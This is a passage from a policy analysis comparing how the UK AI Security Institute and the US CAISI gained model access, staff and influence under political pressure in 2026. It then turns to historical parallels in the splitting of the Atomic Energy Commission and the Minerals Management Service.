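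AISI has lost Leung as its full-time technology chief and Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist, both of whom came from leading AI developers. No one has blamed the reorganisation for either departure. How well AISI replaces them will be better evidence of whether it can still attract such expertise than the job advertisements it published in August.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's most visible use of its access to Burnham was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). De Zoete and Nate Burnikell, both directors of AISI, wrote to him on Sunday 29 November, and Burnham read two passages from the letter to a committee of senior MPs the following afternoon.

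The first passage was about AI companies using AI to build their next models. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was evidence this was speeding up development, but that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". At the extreme, AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second passage was the warning that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

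The letter is far from the reassurance that critics of close ties with developers expect. A captured institute would be unlikely to tell the prime minister that nobody knows how to make its partners' future products safe. But some developers were already saying much the same. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", as White reminded MPs, so the letter did not put AISI at odds with the company whose models it had most recently struggled to get.

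Burnham used the letter to launch four principles for an international agreement, which he wants to pursue when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under these principles, people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Developers should also aim for public benefit and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

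The timing makes it unlikely that the letter changed the prime minister's mind. Burnham told the MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. A press release on the same theme, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), went online that afternoon, about ten minutes before No. 10 published the letter. Governments rarely settle a new position on AI between a Sunday and a Monday afternoon. More probably, AISI's advice over the preceding weeks had helped to shape the position, and the letter made public what Burnham had already heard.

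Burnham had other reasons to act. According to the transcript published by Byrne, some people in the leading AI companies had told him that intervention was needed. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham was also about to take over the G20 presidency and needed a subject for it. AISI, the developers and the news all gave him reason to intervene, so a better test of AISI's influence would be a case in which it recommended something that developers opposed.

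The letter is even weaker evidence about political control. AISI posted it on its own website, but only after the prime minister had promised to publish it, and the letter's message suited his wish to lead an international debate. Nobody yet knows what would happen to a letter that criticised Burnham's AI policy.

Burnham's attention has so far brought AISI a larger, more international audience but no new powers. In its answer of 3 December, the Foreign Office promised that AISI would publish details of new technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. But none of the four principles, as Burnham described them, would give AISI a legal right to see a model.

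### A committee kept waiting

AISI was slower to answer Parliament than to advise the prime minister. In July the Commons business committee asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. AISI took almost two months to offer a date, which fell in the recess for party conferences, when MPs would be away. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained in a letter to de Zoete on 7 September that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He demanded a reply by 15 September.

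The delay may have an innocent explanation. The request arrived in the month when Burnham abolished AISI's department, and de Zoete became director only in August. A body going through such a change can easily mislay an invitation, which is the sort of lost focus that Dunlop predicted. No source confirms that the reorganisation was to blame, but a slow reply is in any case a much smaller failing than a refusal.

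The reorganisation made it less clear which MPs should question AISI. Most Commons committees scrutinise a particular department. The business committee covers BIST, which does not include AISI, and the science committee was set up to cover DSIT, which no longer exists. Byrne sent a copy of the complaint to Narayan, addressing him as a minister in both departments. Narayan's split role weakens AISI's insulation, but it also gave the committee a minister to complain to.

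Greater independence would not have solved this problem by itself. An arm's-length AISI could ignore MPs just as easily unless a law required it to report to them, and it would have no minister to take the blame. In November Byrne's committee published its own report on AI safety. At the end of that month Byrne questioned the prime minister, Burnham, in public about AISI's warning, and Burnham had brought the letter with him.

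## The US institute inside the Commerce Department

Britain took AISI out of its growth department in July 2026, but CAISI, its American counterpart, has always been in the US Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. CAISI is therefore a test of whether closeness to industrial policy brings access, expertise and influence. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with five leading developers. But in the same year it lost two directors, officials told it to stop publishing its reports, and it had little visible part in the government's harshest action against an AI company.

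### A testing unit in a standards agency

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces the institute to a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Congress had passed no law creating a testing body, so the administration had to put one inside an existing agency. It chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST had already written a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The agency does not regulate, and companies were used to working with it on standards they could adopt or ignore.

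NIST's aims and those of its parent department can conflict. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Commerce's mission, to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", could sometimes clash with safety. Commerce also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. One cabinet secretary therefore promotes American companies, oversees the people who test their models, and can stop them from selling abroad. Araujo and colleagues thought institutes would collaborate better with developers if other agencies did the regulating. In the US another agency does, but it reports to the same secretary as the institute.

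ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, calls CAISI "an independent division" of the department. No statute protects that independence, because Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law. A commerce secretary can change its mission with an announcement, as Howard Lutnick did in June 2025 when he took the word "safety" out of its name.

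CAISI was renamed in autumn 2026, and its mission now appears on a NIST web page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI is to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI. It is to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and compare American models with those of rival countries. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so some of the work of promoting industry falls to CAISI itself.

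### From two agreements to five

The institute reached its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. They covered major new models before and after release. Late that year, the institute and AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. Both developers had therefore agreed to give the institute access while it still had "safety" in its name, about ten months before Lutnick gave it a friendlier mission.

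CAISI also kept testing models after the change, although Axios had expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI. It published a study of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and continued to work with AISI, the British institute. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. Anybody could download Kimi K3, so the test provides little evidence about access to American developers' models.

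CAISI renegotiated its first two agreements after the change of mission. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new terms reflect Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It does not say which terms changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI gained or lost from the changes.

The same announcement, on 5 May 2026, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It shows that CAISI's access can be extensive. Developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. That total counts all evaluations since the institute was founded, whether done before or after a model's release, so it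 cannot show whether access improved under the new mission.

Transformer reports that Commerce removed the section about the three new agreements from its website later that month without explanation. The agreements seem to have stayed in force, since two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July that testing was continuing as before.

### Why developers let CAISI in

The timing of CAISI's three new agreements suggests that they had more to do with AI's growing hacking ability and a shift in the White House's approach than with Lutnick's changes. People who favour closeness could say that industry signed because Lutnick had made CAISI more useful to it, but the new mission had been in place for eleven months before the three developers signed. Until then, the only partnerships CAISI had announced were the two from 2024. Anthropic had revealed Claude Mythos Preview, with its unusual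 hacking ability, just four weeks before the announcement, and Axios described a White House in the middle of a "sharp change" away from innovation without guardrails.

The content of the agreements also supports security concern as the better explanation for the growth in access, because a body that existed only to help industry would have little use for classified testing or for models without safeguards. The new mission may still have made access easier. A developer deals with one office instead of several, and may be more relaxed about showing its models to people whose job includes opposing foreign regulation. As far as outsiders can see, CAISI has not lost any access because of the mission.

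Developers may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules. The day before the announcement, reports appeared that the administration was considering requiring government clearance for new models. Negotiations on the three agreements must have begun before those reports, but the companies may already have known what officials were discussing.

Refusal then came to look riskier. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, but ten days later Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic. In July the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's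 procedure, S&P Global (2026) reported. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, likewise says of the order that a government can also command what companies offer voluntarily, and adds that early cooperation can help a developer win government contracts.

American developers therefore give voluntary access to a government that could cut off their foreign customers. AISI has no such power behind it. This makes CAISI weaker evidence that closeness to industry helps, because a more distant institute might have got the same models under the same threat.

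CAISI's access also began to diverge from the government's in June. The executive order gave the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency are to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking. These centres already work for the security agencies and are insulated from industry because they do not depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

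Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI's mission covers unclassified evaluations. By the end of the spring, more developers than ever were willing to show it their models, but a much more powerful agency was doing a version of its work.

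### Directors, staff and money

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI, but Burns lasted only four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that the new director had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from Commerce, which said it had picked somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. It also reports that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve.

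The administration was openly quarrelling with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the government had declared it a supply chain risk. Transformer also attributes the removal partly to hostility towards the company.

The government does not seem to have been applying a general rule about conflicts of interest. Such a rule should also have counted Burns's time at OpenAI, but the reports mention only Anthropic. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also came from OpenAI, where he led work on aligning models with human intentions. There is still a respectable argument for keeping a developer's recent employee out of the job, because an official can be loyal to a past employer as well as a future one. The studies of staff moves at the patent office and elsewhere looked at favours to future employers.

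Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official who said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna's letter cites public reporting that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, but Axios describes an abrupt resignation and gives no indication that he was forced out. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. Commerce expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the job was still vacant in November.

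In spite of this, CAISI had good technical staff. Transformer wrote in July that many people considered them some of the strongest in Washington. But AISI had about 200 staff, more than three times as many as CAISI, which puts CAISI below 70. The AP story mentions departures since then but not how many people left or why.

The funding gap is larger still. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which AP puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer put CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much. Its CAISI figure includes half of a $10 million government loan that CAISI can spend over two years. Both comparisons imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million.

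| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Fewer than 70, by Transformer's comparison | About 200 |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Acting director who also runs NIST | Permanent director since August |
| Place in government | Standards agency inside the business department | Cabinet Office, since July |

Commerce's closeness to industry did not bring CAISI a budget to match its task, even though OpenAI asked policymakers to give it more money and support. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but House rules stopped them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, though Transformer gave it almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

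On expertise, CAISI offers little support to either side of the argument about insulation. It attracted very good people while it was in a business department and under political pressure, but its small budget limited how many it could hire. The Burns episode points to a risk that the usual case against insulation leaves out. If a minister or president falls out with a developer, its former employees may decide that a government job is too precarious. AISI's ties to developers have so far helped it hire its leaders, but the same kind of tie apparently disqualified Burns.

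### Reports that stopped appearing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works in the White House. They worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its results with other agencies.

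Security can justify removing details from a report, but CAISI had been able to publish useful studies without giving attackers instructions.

Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to reconsider. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had become a trusted partner of the leading developers. He also praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models, through which CAISI had warned American companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

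The pause was not complete. NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came out the same month. A government that wants its own companies to win has less reason to hide weaknesses in their foreign rivals' models.

Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have become narrower. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had reportedly dropped such findings from its latest evaluations. He asked Lutnick to explain this, along with the missing web pages and the blocked reports, by 1 September. In November, AP still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

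Developers can meanwhile tell the public what CAISI thinks of them. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, it wrote that CAISI had tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be accurate, but readers heard it from the company selling the product, while CAISI was under orders not to publish its own reviews. Milgrom's theory suggests that developers will pass on such verdicts mainly when they are favourable, a bias that a public institute is supposed to correct.

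### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export-control order of 12 June is the best test of CAISI's influence, because it depended on the kind of technical question CAISI exists to answer. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the question was how dangerous that was.

Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the remaining controls after about two and a half weeks. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including looking for and addressing security risks.

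Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Commerce based the order on its power over technologies essential to national security and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Commerce had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as something it could control. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three of its published opinions had taken the opposite view of similar services. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada asked a court to strike the order down.

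Officials and journalists disagree about CAISI's part in the order. At the July hearing, Kessler said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether the export bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and named CAISI. Kessler's answers suggested that CAISI's findings led to the order.

Transformer says CAISI was only peripherally involved. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and officials briefed Fall on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people the president listened to, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and several business leaders. Fall was not among the officials Politico listed as having discussed the government's response. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic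 the following Monday.

Both accounts could be true, because CAISI may have produced an assessment that others then used, misread or ignored. Kessler had a reason to emphasise the assessment, because a member of Congress had just asked whether the order followed a complaint to the White House from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the complaint, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

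Anthropic's statement about its safeguards supports Transformer's account, though not conclusively. If CAISI thought even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its view was an odd basis for an order that cut off every foreigner's access to the model. But strong safeguards can have one serious gap, CAISI may have formed that opinion only after 12 June, and Anthropic is not a neutral source. Still, no one has produced a CAISI finding that recommended the controls.

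People with personal access to the president seem to have had more effect in both directions. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles did not usually handle day-to-day AI policy, but was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial system and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Transformer adds that Wiles and Bessent pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring its models.

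CAISI's technical staff appear to have had little part in the decision, even though their own minister signed the order and the export bureau was in the same department. AISI's chief technology officer, by contrast, was advising the prime minister personally. An institute's influence seems to depend less on which department it belongs to than on whether the people making the decision know its staff and want their opinion.

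Public evidence of CAISI's effect on developers' products is also hard to find. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with finding none. Developers write these documents, and CAISI may report its findings through classified channels, so the comparison could understate its work. But both companies had credited both institutes with help in 2025, which makes the lack of credit for CAISI in the later documents more noticeable.

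Members of both parties in Congress disliked how the government had handled the models. Five Democratic senators asked what legal authority and standards the restrictions were based on, and called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). A published assessment by CAISI would have answered part of their question.

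### Staff who answer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

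AP's story of 8 November described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that people at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether this was a milder version of the same plan or a step towards it.

Some people told AP that an institute nearer to Trump might gain prominence and perhaps funding. CAISI's experience in June makes this plausible, since the people with the most say over Anthropic's models either worked in the White House or had friends there. CAISI is also short of money, and a president who cares about a small agency can ask Congress to give it more.

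Others feared that the White House would politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or have CAISI's findings altered or toned down to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to hold such posts. The AP story gives no example of an altered finding.

White House officials had been directing CAISI for months. According to the report that Reuters relays, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage it about six months before October, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. Cairncross took part in the June decision to stop CAISI's reports. When Budd wanted that decision changed, he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick. The autumn arrangement therefore brought the staff closer to people who already had power over them. Months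 of shared management had not given CAISI a permanent director or much influence over Fable 5, so there is little reason yet to expect the new arrangement to increase its influence.

AISI's move to the Cabinet Office also brought it closer to the head of government, but ministers described its new position in a public document and AISI kept publishing. CAISI's staff have an informal channel to the White House, their acting director has another full-time job, and their reports are paused. If someone at the White House asks for a change to a finding, the request may leave no record that Congress could examine.

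### Capture or political control

Critics of CAISI often conflate the complaint that politicians direct it with the complaint that it serves industry. The main decisions about it since 2025 look different when one considers who made them and whether developers benefited.

| Decision | Who took it | Did developers gain? |
|---|---|---|
| New mission, June 2025 | The commerce secretary | Yes. It gave them a contact in government and an ally against foreign rules |
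| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | The White House, by most accounts | No obvious gain, and a snub to Anthropic |
| Pause in public reports, June 2026 | White House officials | Partly. It spared them bad publicity, but OpenAI had just asked for a stronger CAISI |
| Export controls, June 2026 | The commerce secretary, with others competing for influence | No. Anthropic lost its newest products for weeks |
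| Reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | The White House | Too early to tell |

Most of this is political control. Only the new mission clearly favours the industry, and an elected government chose it openly. But an agency that has to defend American companies against foreign regulation always has a reason to describe their products favourably, whether or not any company asks it to. Stigler would have looked less at CAISI's staff than at the politicians who wrote its instructions and their supporters.

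Companies may also have influenced some of the political decisions. Transformer counts business leaders among those who influenced the export order, and if Amazon's complaint did prompt it, one private company triggered government action against another in which it is a large investor. RUSI argues that without shared standards for access, governments can also capture developers, because each company has to negotiate alone with a state that can punish it. Anthropic, which the government had already labelled a supply chain risk, was in a weak position to refuse anything.

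Distance from politicians might have prevented some of CAISI's troubles in 2026, but distance from developers would not have prevented any. A director with a fixed term would have been harder to remove after four days, and a legal right to publish would have made the June instruction harder to give. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's duties into law. According to Transformer, this would protect CAISI from political influence and might help it recruit. Such a law would not have stopped Lutnick from signing the export order without listening to CAISI.

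Critics who focus on which department houses CAISI could also overlook political control. The same bill calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, and some members of Congress have discussed the departments of Energy, State or War, partly because Commerce's duty to promote growth can conflict with safety. Each of these departments has useful knowledge, and Energy has supercomputers and national security experience. Moving to any of them would separate CAISI from the promotion of business, but the president appoints and can dismiss the heads of all three.

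The secrecy extends to the testing scheme as a whole. In September the administration agreed to produce documents about it after a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then sent a letter declining to hand over the key ones.

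## Splitting promotion from safety in nuclear power and offshore drilling

The United States has twice split an agency that both promoted an industry and regulated its safety. Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, and the Interior Department divided the Minerals Management Service (MMS) after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Proposals to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department are similar. But companies needed these agencies' permission to run a reactor or drill offshore, whereas a developer can release a model without asking AISI or CAISI. The two splits are therefore weak evidence about how insulation affects voluntary access, but better evidence about how it affects expertise and influence.

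### An agency with three jobs

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology, until then almost a government monopoly, to private companies. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for continuing to make nuclear weapons, promoting private nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), by the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over safety, calls these jobs in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". AEC officials had good reason to care about safety because they knew a bad accident could destroy the young industry, but they also worried that strict rules would scare off investors. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth.

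Promotion soon affected a safety decision. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. It was the first application under the AEC's own scheme for encouraging private reactors. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the AEC privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway.

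Promotion also affected research spending. By the late 1960s reactors had become so large that a melted core might break out of the containment building, so public safety depended on the emergency cooling system. The AEC planned a reactor in Idaho to test such systems, but it moved money from this and other safety projects to breeder reactors, despite complaints from the advisory committee and its own regulatory staff.

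In small experiments in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water. About 90% of it ran out through the break that had drained the test reactor and never reached the core. The simulated core was nine inches long, while a power reactor's is 144 inches, so the experiments did not prove that real systems would fail. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) nevertheless tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

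In Laffont and Tirole's theory, a firm pays an agency to hide what it finds. No company had to ask the AEC to do this, because the AEC had its own project to protect. Rules about officials' shareholdings and later jobs would not have helped, since the conflict came from the AEC's legal duties.

Outsiders eventually got some of the information. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, attacked the AEC's hurried new rules on emergency cooling, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC held public hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The hearings led to small but important changes in the rules.

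The AEC's leaders had begun to change course before Congress split it. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told industry groups not to expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles, and said it should act as a "referee serving the public interest". Walker also credits the regulatory staff with imposing many requirements that the industry opposed. But disputes over cooling and nuclear waste continued, and Schlesinger could not restore public trust in an agency that still both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

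### Dividing the staff and the laboratories

Critics wanted to separate the regulators of nuclear power from its promoters, while Nixon wanted to speed up reactor licensing during the energy crisis of 1973–74. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over weapons and the development of nuclear power, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety.

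Congress had to decide how the nuclear safety regulator would keep its expertise after leaving the AEC, a problem that insulating AISI would also raise. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Senate Committee on Government Operations, 1974), a report on an early version of the law, describes one committee's answer. ERDA was to get the national laboratories and a large technical staff. The Nixon administration's bill would have left the regulator without its own researchers and dependent on ERDA's staff or outside contractors. The senators thought this would leave the separation incomplete. They expected the regulator to receive the "vast majority" of the 54 people in the AEC's reactor safety research office, and they guaranteed the regulator's staff access to ERDA's information and facilities.

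Those 54 people managed research that contractors carried out, mostly in government laboratories. The regulator would therefore have people who could choose the questions and judge the answers, while the promoting agency kept the expensive equipment. The committee expected the whole reorganisation to add only about $4 million a year to the government's costs, most of it for the regulator's technical work. An AI safety institute outside the ministries could use a similar arrangement, with its own testers and a legal right to use the government's computers, although secret intelligence would be harder to share this way.

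The senators also wanted more information to reach the regulator and the public. Their bill required nuclear companies, their suppliers and all their employees to report defects promptly. It also required the regulator to meet good-faith requests for safety studies from citizen groups that challenged a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite later proposed a similar role for public interest groups.

The NRC did the same licensing and rule-making that the AEC's regulatory staff had done for two decades, so it did not have to build its expertise from nothing. Walker's main argument for the split is that it gave regulators more influence, because the NRC had the final decision on safety questions and officials who wanted to develop nuclear power could no longer override it so easily. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a reassuring study of reactor accidents that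 the AEC had commissioned in 1972. An agency that still had to promote reactors might have found that harder.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radioactivity got out.

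The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by John Kemeny, noted that Congress had meant to separate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from the promotion of nuclear power. But an NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The inquiry found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put safety first. For example, the NRC labelled a problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and could then license each of those plants without solving it.

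The Kemeny commission traced part of the trouble to beliefs shared by the industry and the NRC. According to its chapter *Attitudes and Practices*, the belief that plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction after years of operation without evidence of harm to the public. Roger Mattson, an NRC safety director, used the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes at a hearing. He explained that people had seen the operator as "a force for good", so they concentrated on faulty equipment and overlooked human mistakes. Time's *Energy* reported that the plant's operator training had met the NRC's standards, which the inquiry judged "shallow".

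The NRC also hired a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead a separate inquiry. His 1980 report blamed poor management at the NRC more than favouritism towards the industry. Both inquiries recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator.

These findings do not show that the split was useless, since the NRC was only four years old, many of its staff had worked for the AEC, and nobody can know how an undivided AEC would have performed. But the new statute alone had not changed how people thought. Although the NRC no longer had a duty to promote reactors, it had a queue of companies waiting for licences, which could lead to much the same priorities.

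The NRC also had enough legal power to get information. Walker writes that malfunctions like the one at Three Mile Island had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together or passed on the warning. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse such reports and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. This brought it closer to the companies without making it responsible for their growth again, so a regulator can be kept out of promotion and still be close to the people who run the technology.

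Even after the reforms, the Washington watchdog group POGO accused the NRC, in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), of giving in to the industry for nearly twenty years and letting serious safety problems go unfixed. POGO campaigns against government failures, so it presents only the case against the NRC, but its report is a reminder that an agency separated from promotion can still be too close to the industry.

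### The NRC's independence since 2024

Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) new tools to strengthen its workforce in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, according to the agency's *Governing Legislation*. In a 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which brought back some of the promotional work that Congress had removed in 1974. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules to carry out the order, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

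In July of the same year, the NRC proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable". It said the public would still have adequate protection, according to *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible* (Rowe, 2026). In October it finalised a rule that lets licence applicants use test data from reactor projects run by the departments of Energy and War. The senators of 1974 also wanted the regulator to have the promoters' data, but they wanted it to have its own researchers check the data.

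Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, defended its autonomy in June but added that "independence does not mean isolation". In an article of that title, Acharya (2026) reports Nieh's view that soaring demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster. A fast review can be careful, and some old rules may be stricter than the evidence justifies, but both are harder for outsiders to judge when there are fewer independent checks. A House bill would scale down a committee that independently reviews new reactors, as Patteson (2026) reports in *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*. Independent reviewers had doubts about the breeder reactor near Detroit in 1956.

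The NRC's legal protection has also weakened. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the limits that protected independent agencies from the president, according to Totenberg (2026) in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics said the president could use the ruling against the NRC. The president had already redirected the NRC through the executive order a year earlier, while the old protections still stood.

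Half a century after the split, the NRC is still separate from the Department of Energy, but it is not insulated from the president's energy policy. A law giving CAISI's director a fixed term would probably offer less protection now than it would have before the Supreme Court's ruling. British law has no equivalent ruling, so the same reform could work better for AISI.

### The Minerals Management Service

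The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and inspected the rigs. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and about four million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days. Carrigan notes in *Reform in Real Time* that the spill was more than ten times the size of the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill.

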